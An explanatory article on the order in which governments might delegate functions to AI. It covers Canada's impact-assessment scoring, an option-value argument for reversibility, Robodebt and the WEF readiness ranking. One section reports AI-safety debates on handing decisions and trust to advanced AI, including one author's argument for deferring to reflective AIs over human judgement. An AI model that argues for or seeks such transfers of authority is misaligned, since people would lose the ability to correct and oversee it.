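# Which Government Functions to Delegate to AI First

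## What it means to delegate a government function to AI

Governments delegate work to artificial intelligence when they give an AI system a defined part in a regular state function, such as assessing benefit claims, issuing permits or drafting safety rules. The part may be as small as finding the right paragraph in a file or as large as making a decision that binds a citizen. No government can hand over everything at once, so officials and researchers have begun to ask which functions should go first. Most answers follow one of two rules. The first is to start with functions where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. The second is to start where AI adds the most value. The two rules often lead to the same choices, but sometimes to opposite ones. Applying either requires a clear idea of which functions are candidates.

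### Functions, rules and discretion

A function is a recurring government activity with a clear result, such as paying child benefit. "Social policy" is too broad to count, and "using a chatbot" names a tool rather than a function.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegating a job from merely splitting it into pieces, because delegating also transfers authority and responsibility, and so raises the question of who answers for the result. For example, an AI that corrects the spelling in a minister's letters has only received a task, but one that chooses which letters the minister sees has received some authority, whether or not anybody meant to grant it.

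Governments have long delegated power to human agents. Legislatures give power to expert agencies that know far more than they do, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American law deals with this gap in knowledge. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts that cannot judge the technical merits of a decision can still check whether the agency gave its true reasons. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and he writes about the governance of AI itself, but the basic idea that a delegation has a stated purpose and limits, and that somebody can review it, also applies to delegating other government functions to AI.

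Much of what a state does to a particular person takes the form of an administrative decision. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, defines an administrative decision as a legally binding decision about what is lawful in one case for one person or firm. Examples are granting unemployment benefit and refusing permission to build a house.

Government decisions differ in how much the law leaves open. A bound decision follows from fixed rules once officials know the facts. If a pension starts at a certain age, for example, the date of birth determines when it starts. MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon*, a law firm's glossary, describes bound decisions as those where the law leaves little or no room for judgment. Officials have discretion when the rules do not settle the answer and they have to weigh considerations against each other, as a parole board does. *Germany*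 (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a chapter on automated decisions in German administration, contrasts tax assessment, which consists largely of routine measures, with police law, where fairness requires looking at each situation individually. German law on general administrative procedure allows full automation only where officials have no discretion.

In practice the two kinds overlap. Establishing the facts can take judgement, for instance when a benefit depends on whether two people live together as a couple. Turning a rule into software takes judgement too. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may exclude women who took maternity leave. In such hand-coded systems, they write, discretion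 moves from the official who handles the case to the software, and so in effect to the people who specify it.

Government functions fall into four broad kinds for the purpose of deciding which to delegate first. Advice means informing the people who decide, such as by briefing a mayor or answering a farmer's question about a subsidy. Deciding individual cases covers benefit claims, permits, fines and tax assessments. Writing regulations means making rules for a whole class of people or firms, such as how much of a chemical a factory may release, and most of that work is discretionary. Constitutional functions are the ones the rest of the state depends on, including passing laws, judging disputes and commanding armed force.

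### Degrees of authority and the grid

The degree of authority is how far the AI's output takes effect without a human. At the lowest degree, the AI gives advice and an official decides. At the second, the AI prepares the whole decision, which takes effect when a human signs it. At the third, the AI's decision takes effect immediately, and officials later review every case or a sample and can undo decisions. At the fourth, the office plans no review of the AI's decision, though the person concerned may still have a right of appeal.

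On Roehl's coarser scale, the software presents data to the public servant, also suggests a decision, or decides alone. The finer scale is useful because signing and reviewing afterwards fail in different ways. An official who must sign can stop a wrong decision before it hurts anyone, but this creates a queue. Reviewing afterwards keeps the queue short, but the harm may already be done. Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which covers research teams that include AI agents, notes that an agent acting as critic may spot a problem without having the authority to stop the work. A human reviewer in a ministry can be in the same position.

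Crossing the four kinds of function with the four degrees gives a grid of sixteen cells.

| Kind of function | Advice | Decision signed by a human | Decision reviewed afterwards | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | AI finds facts for a briefing that an official writes | AI writes the briefing and an official approves it | AI answers the public directly and officials check a sample later | AI answers the public and the office checks nothing |
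| Deciding individual cases | AI points out a missing document in a benefit claim | AI drafts the award and a caseworker signs | AI pays the claim and auditors examine payments later | AI settles the claim for good |
| Writing regulations | AI lists outdated rules | AI drafts a rule and the head of the agency signs | AI's rule takes force and the agency reviews it later | AI's rule stands |
| Constitutional functions | AI summarises a case file for a judge | AI drafts the judgment and the judge signs | AI gives judgment and a court may reopen it | AI's judgment binds |

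Each government function moves across this grid separately, so an order of delegation is a list of which function moves to which column, and when. A ministry may let software pay child benefit and review the payments only afterwards, while the officials who draft its rules still treat AI output as advice. The question of whether cases should come "before" regulations is therefore unclear until someone names the columns. Even on this coarse grid, if all four rows start at advice and each moves one column at a time, the twelve moves can be made in 369,600 different orders.

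A single cell in the grid can hide differences between the stages of a function. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* summarises the work of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who distinguished four stages of automation (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and allowed a different level at each. A benefits office could automate the collection of payslips entirely and leave the award to a caseworker, but the grid would record only who controls the award. A function may also split between columns. German tax law lets the authorities assess tax exclusively by automated means unless something in the individual case calls for an official, so an ordinary return and an unusual one can sit at opposite ends of the row.

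### Why governments need an order

People can supervise only a limited amount of work. Management scholars use "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI, asking how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The number varies with the domain, and critical tasks need closer and costlier supervision.

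Even a service that only gives information strains this limit. Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot from India's agriculture ministry, handles more than 8,000 questions a day about farm support schemes, as Kannan reports in the *Indian Express*. If an official needed two minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take about 33 officials working eight-hour days. A ministry with five such services would need about 165 officials, or would have to check only a sample of answers. American agencies seem to be adopting AI faster than they are preparing to supervise it. More than half of federal agencies plan pilots of agentic AI, software that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little prompting, but according to the news site PYMNTS fewer than a third have an oversight framework, and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching an agent off.

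Delegating the first functions also provides lessons for later ones, although how much transfers is open to dispute. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams in which people and AI share work, sets a tier of autonomy for each task based on how well defined it is, how easily people can verify the output, what harm an error would cause, and how well AI has performed on that type of task. The performance grade can rise only through evidence from lower tiers, and a system that has never done a given type of task counts as unproven regardless of its general capabilities. By that standard, a good record on parking permits would not count as evidence that an AI can handle parole decisions. The agency's own lessons should transfer better, such as how to log decisions, how to draw a sample, and how long it takes to shut a system down.

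Some functions depend on others. Kannan considers what would happen if Kisan e-Mitra could also read a farmer's records, prepare an application, submit it and track it. Each step needs a new level of administrative authority, since reading records involves personal data and submitting an application is an administrative act. The "blast radius", the number of people or transactions that one error affects, grows with each step. Functions in different rows of the grid can also depend on each other. If AI both drafts and applies the eligibility rules for a benefit, a mistake in the rules reaches every claim, and the caseworkers who might have noticed it no longer handle claims. A government that relies on caseworkers to catch bad rules has a reason not to move both functions rightwards in the same year.

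### Two discussions of the same question

Public administrations adopting AI are asking which functions to delegate first because they have budgets to spend and backlogs to clear. A World Economic Forum article (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 90% of 350 public-sector organisations planned to explore or deploy agentic AI within two to three years. That figure includes plans only to explore the technology, and Capgemini sells services in this field. The same article cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that over 40% of agentic AI projects could be cancelled by 2027, often because organisations moved without knowing where the value lay. Advice on where to begin now includes the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), which rates 70 government workflows by public value and complexity.

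The other discussion concerns AI systems far more capable than today's and staged handover, a plan to widen an AI's governing authority step by step. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust when they rely on AI systems not to do grave harm that those systems could do if they chose to. He counts a decision as handed over even when a human formally approves it, if the human in practice does whatever the AI recommends. On the grid, such a function is formally in the second column but effectively in the fourth. His group, the AI Futures Project, tentatively expects those running AI programmes to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. One reader objected that trust handoff is a slippery concept, that nobody may ever make a choice that feels like handing over trust, and that it is more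 natural to ask how much oversight and how many checks remain. The objection has force, and is one reason to describe a handover cell by cell.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes partial deference, in which people rely on AI in some domains that are hard to check and still do the work themselves in others. Administrators would expect the reverse. *HAIF*, for example, gives AI the least autonomy where people cannot verify its output. The difference presumably comes from how capable the AI is. If AI is far more capable than people, the domains that are hard to check may also be the ones that people handle badly.

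Writers on the handover also disagree about whether to move to the right-hand side of the grid at all. Rost (2026) points out in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always presumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. He sets six conditions for giving a superintelligence even limited authority: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (people can still correct the system), non-domination, subsidiarity (decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them) and institutional resilience. A guest author at Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing over to philosophically reflective AIs, on the grounds that they would be more likely to get important moral questions right. The author answers the worry that this disenfranchises humans by arguing that not handing over disenfranchises far more "expected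 beings", a reply that will persuade only readers who accept that way of counting.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

In late 2026 governments are mostly in the upper left of the grid. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a paper from a New Zealand think tank, cites an analysis of 250 uses of AI in the European Union. Most were for improving public services, the next largest group supported internal management, and relatively few assisted policy decisions.

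Boston's chief information officer uses an agent from the AI company Anthropic to analyse city data and inform policymakers, PYMNTS reports. This is advice about advice, the top left cell. Kisan e-Mitra belongs further right in the same row because its answers go straight to farmers, more than 9.5 million of them by March 2026. Whether those answers count as reviewed afterwards or final depends on how much the ministry checks.

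In the row for individual cases, German authorities use software that prepares or suggests decisions, while an official still decides. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find this kind of support in many fields but almost no full automation. Yet systems that belong in the last column of this row have existed for decades. Roehl cites a 2002 study of Dutch agencies that processed minor traffic offences and student grants without any official. Rystrøm and colleagues would class such systems as hand-coded, since people wrote the rules. They distinguish these from models that learn from data, whether or not people can inspect them, and from general-purpose and agentic systems. Their review of research on AI in government found that 41% of papers drew conclusions broader than the systems studied could support. Automated traffic fines are therefore weak evidence about how a language model would handle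 benefit claims.

Virginia used agentic AI to scan its regulatory documents, which is an advisory role in writing regulations. PYMNTS also credits the technology with cutting permit times by nearly 80%, but that figure doesn't show who signs the permits. Larger moves are still plans. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that it would shift half of its government services and operations to agentic AI within two years.

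In the constitutional row, clear examples of AI with more than advisory authority are hard to find, and the debate is still about whether such authority is permitted. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an Australian proposal for legal controls on autonomous systems, questions whether a constitution that presupposes human office-holders allows legislative, executive or judicial functions to pass to machines at a scale that nobody can meaningfully oversee.

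## Delegating reversible, low-stakes functions first

Under the first, cautious rule, governments would delegate renewing library cards early and removing children from their families very late. The rule combines two tests, low stakes and reversibility, and a function can pass only one. Felling one protected tree by mistake does limited harm but can't be undone. Freezing a company's bank accounts by mistake can do great harm within days, even though the bank can unfreeze them in an hour.

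Starting with low-stakes functions limits the harm from mistakes. The argument for starting with reversible functions is less obvious and comes from economics.

### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. A planner who leaves a valley alone can still build there later, but cannot bring the valley back after building. If the planner expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits misses, so it can be right to hold off even when that comparison favors building.

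The same reasoning applies to handing a function to AI. Suppose a delegation gains 10 if the AI does the work well, which has a probability of 0.7, and loses 20 if it does the work badly. Delegating now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a ministry that had to make a permanent choice today should delegate. But suppose the ministry can wait a year, find out whether the AI does the work well, and delegate only if it does. It then avoids the loss, and if the delay reduces the gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3.

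If the ministry could stop a failing delegation at a total loss of 2 instead of 20, acting now would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, slightly more than waiting. This difference comes entirely from the smaller loss, since the AI is no better than before and the gain is no larger.

Acting now and waiting are equally good when the loss from stopping is about 2.3. If a bad system does 20 units of harm a year, and the harm builds up evenly, the total reaches 2.3 after about six weeks. Officials therefore need to notice problems quickly, as well as have the legal power to reverse a decision. A function whose errors only come to light in an annual audit is less reversible than its legal rules suggest.

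In this example, the ministry loses only a tenth of the gain by waiting. It may lose much more where a backlog of claims leaves people without income, but delegating irreversibly would be the better choice only if waiting lost more than about 86% of the gain.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The argument depends on the ministry learning something while it waits. Critics can reply that a ministry can learn some things only by using the AI, such as how claimants respond to automated letters or whether caseworkers keep checking the AI's work after the first month. A ministry that waits a year and learns nothing faces the same gamble, but its prospects are worth 0.9 instead of 1.

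This is a serious objection, but it holds only if waiting is almost useless. In this example, waiting is better than an irreversible delegation if there is even a 2% chance that the year will settle the question. Governments can usually learn without delegating, for example by testing the system on old cases whose right answers they know, or by watching what happens in another country.

The ministry can also try the system on a small scale. Suppose it delegates a tenth of its cases now and the rest a year later if the trial goes well. The trial is worth only 0.1, but it protects the other nine tenths from a bad outcome, and the whole plan is worth about 5.8.

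| Choice | Result if the AI works well (probability 0.7) | Result if it works badly (probability 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate now, with no way to stop | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 9 | −18 | 0.9 |
| Wait a year and learn the answer | 9 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Delegate a tenth now, the rest if it goes well | 9.1 | −2 | 5.8 |
| Delegate now and stop at a loss of 2 | 10 | −2 | 6.4 |

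A trial gives this benefit only if the tenth resembles the rest and the problems appear within the year. It also exposes real people to a system that may be bad. Canada's rules on automated decisions cover a pilot as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, but not systems that run on sample data or in a test environment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

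The objection also weakens the case for starting with low-stakes functions. A ministry that tries AI on library cards first learns little about how it handles asylum claims or disability benefits. If those are the functions the ministry cares about, it may have to begin with a small trial in those areas.

### Canada's levels of impact

Canada has turned the cautious rule into an administrative procedure. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, requires departments to complete a questionnaire before deploying an automated decision system. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, and the level determines how much human involvement the department must provide.

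The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. The remaining points are for the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as checking the quality of its data or providing a way to appeal.

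The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the rules for each level. Under its 2023 version, the impacts of Level I decisions are usually reversible and brief, while the impacts of Level IV decisions are usually irreversible and perpetual. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

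The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels and gave more detail on what people must do at each level. The adopted text differs from the draft, since the current assessment tool cites several requirements under different section numbers. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published after the amendment, also describes a human final decision at Levels III and IV, though it cites the 2023 version. The table combines the current tool's score ranges with the draft's rules.

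| Level | Share of the maximum score | Likely impact of a decision | Who decides | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | The system may decide; staff check quality and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | The system may decide; staff check quality and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
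| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | A human takes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A human takes the final decision | Treasury Board |

Levels I and II allow automated decisions that officials review afterwards, while Levels III and IV require a human to sign the decision. Higher levels also carry more duties. For example, a department needs no outside expert to review a Level I system, but it must consult at least one for Level II and at least two for Level IV.

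The draft also tightens the rules for the lowest levels. Under the 2023 version, nobody had to approve a Level I or II system before it went live, and departments did not have to tell people that a Level I system was involved in their case. The draft requires both the approval and the notice. It also requires departments to record every human override and use those records to fix problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) presents the override records as a way to document system failures. When decisions take effect without a signature, such records are one of the few ways to find out within weeks that a system is going wrong.

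The directive covers advice as well as automated decisions, including systems that summarise an applicant's file for an officer or recommend approval or refusal. It excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply clear criteria set by law, such as a minimum age of 18. Excluding these bound decisions makes sense if the worry is that software will replace human judgement, but less sense if the worry is harm, because a program that checks a date of birth can deny somebody a whole pension if the date in its records is wrong.

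Some institutions also fall outside the directive altogether. They include the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, and the Canadian Armed Forces.

### How the score treats irreversible harm

Canada describes its levels in terms of reversibility but assigns them using a score that adds up many other factors. Two worked cases show the effect this can have.

A system that scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, falls in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk (62 of 77), the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system in Level II, where it may decide without a human. The same deduction moves any system that scores between about 86 and 99 points from Level III to Level II.

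The deduction is reasonable if the department's measures make mistakes less likely or easier to correct, but the points for reducing risk also reward other things. Consultations account for 10 of the 77 points, so a department could qualify for the deduction without consulting anyone. Audit trails and privacy assessments are useful, but they do not make an eviction easier to reverse.

Under the Treasury Board Secretariat's rules, carrying out the measures that a level requires does not by itself lower the level. A department has to complete a new assessment with updated information and publish the result.

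In a published assessment from Public Services and Procurement Canada, made with an earlier version of the tool, the deduction lowered a raw score of 54 to 46, and the system was in Level II.

The second case is a system with the worst possible impact. Suppose it gets full marks for impact (52) and type of decision (8), and nothing for anything else. Its score is 60 of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. The directive describes very high and irreversible impacts as Level IV, but departments must apply the requirements that follow from the assessment, so the system may act without a human signature.

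Any real system would also score points in the other areas. One that decides whether a refugee may stay would use personal data, and would probably score points for its algorithm and project too. It would need 26 of the 109 points available in these areas to reach Level III, or about 40 if the department qualifies for the 15% deduction. A system with simple rules, clean data and a careful department could stay below that threshold. Those qualities reduce the chance of a mistake, but they don't change what happens to the refugee if the system makes one.

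The questionnaire's instructions add to the problem, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. So a department that has no idea how long the effects of a wrong decision would last gets a lower score than one that knows they would last for years. But according to the argument from the value of waiting, not knowing is the main reason to hold back.

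Reversibility also seems to have become less central to the tool. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. The current version lists these alongside the system's operating context and the risks of its data. The new wording describes the scoring more accurately, but it moves the levels further from the cautious rule.

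Changes to Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment make its scores hard to compare over time. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a score of 30 and level I to a tool that prioritises active Employment Insurance claims. Another gives a lower score, 27, but a higher level, II, to a tool that picks out claims to recalculate, probably because the departments used different versions of the assessment. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the Treasury Board Secretariat has repeatedly updated the criteria and the scoring.

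One remedy would be to let a single answer set a minimum level. If a department says that the harm from a wrong decision is irreversible, the system would go into Level III or higher, whatever the department's other answers. The total score would still help rank systems whose harms officials can repair, where it makes more sense to let a low risk on one question offset a high risk on another.

### Undoing the decision, the harm and the delegation

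Calling a function reversible can mean that officials can undo the decision, undo the harm it caused, or take the function back from the AI. A function is often reversible in one of these senses but not in another.

The decision itself is usually the easiest part to reverse. An official can cancel a fine, or a tribunal can order a ministry to pay a benefit it refused. The law normally provides a procedure and a deadline, and the person affected has to know about both.

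Some harm cannot be undone even when the decision that caused it is easy to cancel. A family that loses its home after being wrongly refused a benefit can get the money a year later, but probably not the home. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of software that scored the risk of their claims. The state later promised compensation, but the authorities had taken more than a thousand children from affected families into care, and money cannot restore the years those families spent apart. The software did not make the final decisions, so keeping AI in an advisory role does not make harm reversible.

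Undoing the delegation means people do the work again. This is simple on the first day, because the caseworkers still work there, but it gets harder every year. If an office stops hiring and loses a tenth of its remaining caseworkers each year, half of them are gone in about six and a half years.

Staff can lose skills even when they stay in their jobs. A caseworker who spends five years approving awards drafted by AI still practises judging whether a draft looks right, but not interviewing a claimant, spotting what is missing from a file or reaching a decision from scratch. The office doesn't notice the loss while the AI performs well, because it doesn't need her to do these things. It finds out when the system fails and thousands of claims arrive at once.

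The cautious rule may lead a government to start with functions that are among the hardest to take back from AI. Functions whose decisions are easiest to undo are often routine ones with many cases, such as renewing permits. A government saves most by cutting staff in these functions, and it would need those staff to take the work back. Routine cases also train new officials for difficult ones. An office that gives all its simple benefit claims to AI may find ten years later that nobody there is experienced enough to decide the complicated claims it kept.

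Canada's directive deals mainly with undoing decisions and has little on taking a function back from an automated system. Departments must tell people how to challenge a decision, and the questionnaire covers how reversible its effects are and how long they last. The 2023 version required some departments to have continuity plans in case a system became unavailable, but the 2024 review proposed removing this requirement because government security policy already covered it. Such plans deal with outages of hours or days. The directive also requires training in using, explaining and overseeing the system, but not in doing the work without it.

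Keeping the ability to take a function back from AI need not be expensive. An office with 200,000 claims a year could have its staff decide a random 5% of them without seeing the AI's answer. At an hour per claim, that would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time caseworkers. Regularly comparing their decisions with the AI's would also help the office notice a failing system in weeks rather than years. A small office would need a larger share, because 5% of its cases might not give even one person enough practice.

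### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software was simple and would hardly count as AI today, but the scheme is a good test of the cautious rule because each decision looked small and reversible.

Australians on benefits had to report their income every two weeks. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with those reports. For example, a student might have earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$500 every two weeks, including the months when she earned nothing. If she could not prove otherwise, the department could conclude that it had overpaid her and demand the money back.

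Each debt was small by government standards. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the total at about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 per person. People could also challenge their debts, first within the department and then before a tribunal. An official who looked at one debt at a time might well have put the function among the first to delegate.

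But A$4,000 was more than three months of the basic unemployment benefit at the time. The people least able to pay had to find old payslips, sometimes from employers that no longer existed, to show that they owed nothing. Under the older procedure, officials could get this information from employers, but automation shifted that work to the people accused of owing money.

The government eventually reversed the decisions, cancelling the debts and repaying the roughly A$751 million it had collected, but it could not undo the harm in the same way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

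The department could easily have ended the delegation at almost any time by dropping the averages, but it took years to do so. Tribunal members ruled as early as 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but those rulings cancelled only the debts of people who had appealed, and the formula stayed in place for everyone else. The government gave up the practice only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By comparison, the ministry in the numerical example had about six weeks to notice a failing system and stop it.

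Robodebt was so damaging because a fault in its formula produced the same mistake in every case it touched. The usual measure of stakes, the harm of one wrong decision, does not capture this. Caseworkers make different mistakes, which appeals can correct one at a time, but correcting a formula's mistakes that way leaves most of them standing. Before counting a function as reversible, a government should therefore find out whether one successful appeal obliges the department to suspend the rule until somebody has checked everyone else's case. If the department only corrects the case that was appealed, the right to appeal does little to limit the harm.

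## Delegating first where AI adds most value

Under the value rule, a government would first delegate the functions where AI does the most good, weighing the risk of mistakes against the gain. Starting with low-risk tasks such as issuing library cards would leave its worst backlogs for later.

AI may add value by handling more cases, cutting the cost of each one, avoiding errors that officials make, or shortening waiting times. The function that gains most in one of these ways may not gain most in another. Suppose a country issues 500,000 parking permits a year and AI saves five minutes of staff time on each. The country also decides 20,000 disability claims a year, and AI saves an hour of staff time and 30 days of waiting on each. At £30 an hour, the permits save £1.25 million and the claims only £600,000. But the claims also save 600,000 days of waiting, so they are the better place to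 start if sparing somebody a day without income is worth more than about £1.08. A ministry that counts only its own costs will choose the permits, because it is the claimants who go without income while they wait.

Avoided errors are harder to count because they depend on how often officials get cases wrong now. An office can learn that only by having someone decide a sample of old cases again.

### The World Economic Forum's ranking

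In April 2026, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini used the value rule to rank 70 government functions. Experts scored each function from 1 to 4 on nine criteria. Three criteria make up its potential: whether software can do the work without human judgement, whether the work needs an AI agent or simpler software would do, and how often the function occurs or how much it matters. The other six make up its complexity, with three covering practical barriers (poor data, computer systems that are hard to connect, and resistance from staff) and three covering risks (unfairness, the severity and reversibility of errors, and privacy).

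Potential is the average of its three marks. Complexity is the average of the barrier score and the risk score, each also an average of three marks. Readiness is potential minus complexity. Calculating benefits, for example, scores 3.33 − (1.33 + 2.33)/2 = 1.5. Functions that score above 1.5 are suitable for early deployment with safeguards, those between 1.0 and 1.5 for a phased introduction, and the rest for monitoring and longer preparation.

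The Forum published the three averages for every function but not the final score, which the last column of this table works out.

| Rank | Function | Potential | Barriers | Risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity monitoring | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 2.17 |
| 6 | Tender preparation and awarding | 3.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 12 | Benefit calculation and distribution | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.50 |
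| 13 | Fraud detection and prevention | 3.67 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| 30 | Data quality assurance and validation | 3.00 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 49 | Policy option formulation and drafting | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 61 | Eligibility assessment and verification | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 | −0.17 |
| 63 | Crisis response coordination | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 | −0.33 |
| 70 | Employee performance management | 1.67 | 3.00 | 3.33 | −1.50 |

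The ranking already reflects a good deal of caution because the formula subtracts complexity. On potential alone, eligibility assessment and crisis coordination would tie for 23rd, and fraud detection would rise from 13th to a tie for fourth.

Calculating a benefit and deciding who is entitled to it are steps in handling the same claim, yet they are 49 places apart in the ranking. The gap makes sense if the calculation is a bound decision and eligibility depends on sensitive facts that take judgement to establish. But the fault in Robodebt lay in a calculation, and the software in the Dutch childcare scandal scored claims for fraud risk. Both kinds of work rank near the top. In this scoring, a large number of cases can only raise a function's rank, although it also multiplies any systematic error in the software.

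### How much weight the ranking can bear

One of the nine criteria covers reversibility, together with how severe an error would be and how critical the function is. Raising its mark from 1 to 4 lowers readiness by half a point on a scale from −3 to 3. Each of the three potential marks counts twice as much. A function with full marks for potential, a 4 on this criterion and a 2 on everything else would score 1.67 and belong in the top tier. Canada's impact score has the same weakness, since in both systems good marks elsewhere can offset irreversible harm.

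The best-known result of the exercise is that half of the 70 functions are ready or nearly ready. This share depends heavily on where the Forum drew the line. The main text describes the tiers as shares of the list (the top 14%, the next 36% and the bottom 50%), while the appendix gives score thresholds of 1.5 and 1.0, which it describes as an expert consensus. Applied to the published averages, these thresholds do produce tiers of exactly 10, 25 and 35 functions. But eight functions score exactly 1.0. If a function had to score above 1.0 to qualify, just as it must score above 1.5 for the top tier, only 27 (39%) would pass. A slightly lower threshold would add the seven functions that score 0.83 and raise the share to 60%. One expert changing one complexity mark by one point can move any of these functions across the line.

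The top and bottom of the list are more stable, since it would take 14 such changes to bring cybersecurity monitoring down to the level of eligibility assessment. The Forum describes the tiers as an aid to sequencing rather than sharp boundaries, and a ministry can reasonably use the ranking to tell the top from the bottom while ignoring the order in the middle.

The Forum's text and its table disagree in several places. The text places two-thirds of public service functions in the high-readiness area, but the table puts only three of fifteen there, and the share reaches two-thirds only if the middle tier is included. The text discusses data quality assurance among the high-readiness functions, but it ranks 30th and barely makes the middle tier. The text also uses eligibility decisions as an example of the middle tier, although eligibility assessment ranks 61st. Ommundsen, in *Where should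 governments start with agentic AI?*, introduces the framework on the Forum's behalf with a citizen who applies for housing benefit on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning, three agencies have assessed and approved the claim without any employee logging in. That would combine eligibility assessment with orchestrating services across agencies, which ranks 64th.

The criteria also measure something narrower than value to the public. A function scores lower if ordinary software could do the work, so setting a pension's start date from a date of birth would score poorly on that criterion, however many people it served. That makes sense for someone deciding where to buy AI agents, but a government choosing what to automate first may do better with a function that needs no agent. Resistance from staff also counts against a function, and staff may resist because they fear for their jobs or because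 they know the records are wrong.

The criteria also don't cover how well people do the work now. This matters most for functions that a government wants to hand over because officials do them badly. Awarding public contracts is an obvious candidate where officials take bribes, since a system that makes mistakes but can't be bribed could still be an improvement. However, corruption may move to the people who write the award criteria, maintain the software or decide which bids reach it. Past awards would be poor data for training or testing the system. The Forum's sixth-ranked function also combines two very different jobs. Checking whether a bid includes the required certificates is advisory, while choosing the winner commits public money and binds the losing firms. A government could delegate the checking years before it delegated the choice.

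Capgemini co-wrote the framework, and its *Why is agentic AI the focus of our latest GovTech collaboration?* promotes agents as a way to save time and reduce errors. Four other technology firms (HP, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Scale AI) supplied examples. These commercial interests don't make the marks wrong, and Capgemini and its co-authors put half of all functions in the bottom tier, warn against rushing, and concede that simpler tools are sometimes more appropriate. But because they published averages rather than the nine marks for each function, outsiders can't check how they judged the reversibility of errors in, say, fraud detection.

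### Time saved and work done

Most estimates of AI's value in government offices start with the time staff save. The largest British trial, described in the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, gave 20,000 government employees an AI assistant built into their office software. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*), or about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. If they used all of that time for work, the gain would equal about 1,170 extra staff. But the savings are self-reported, and people can misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken.

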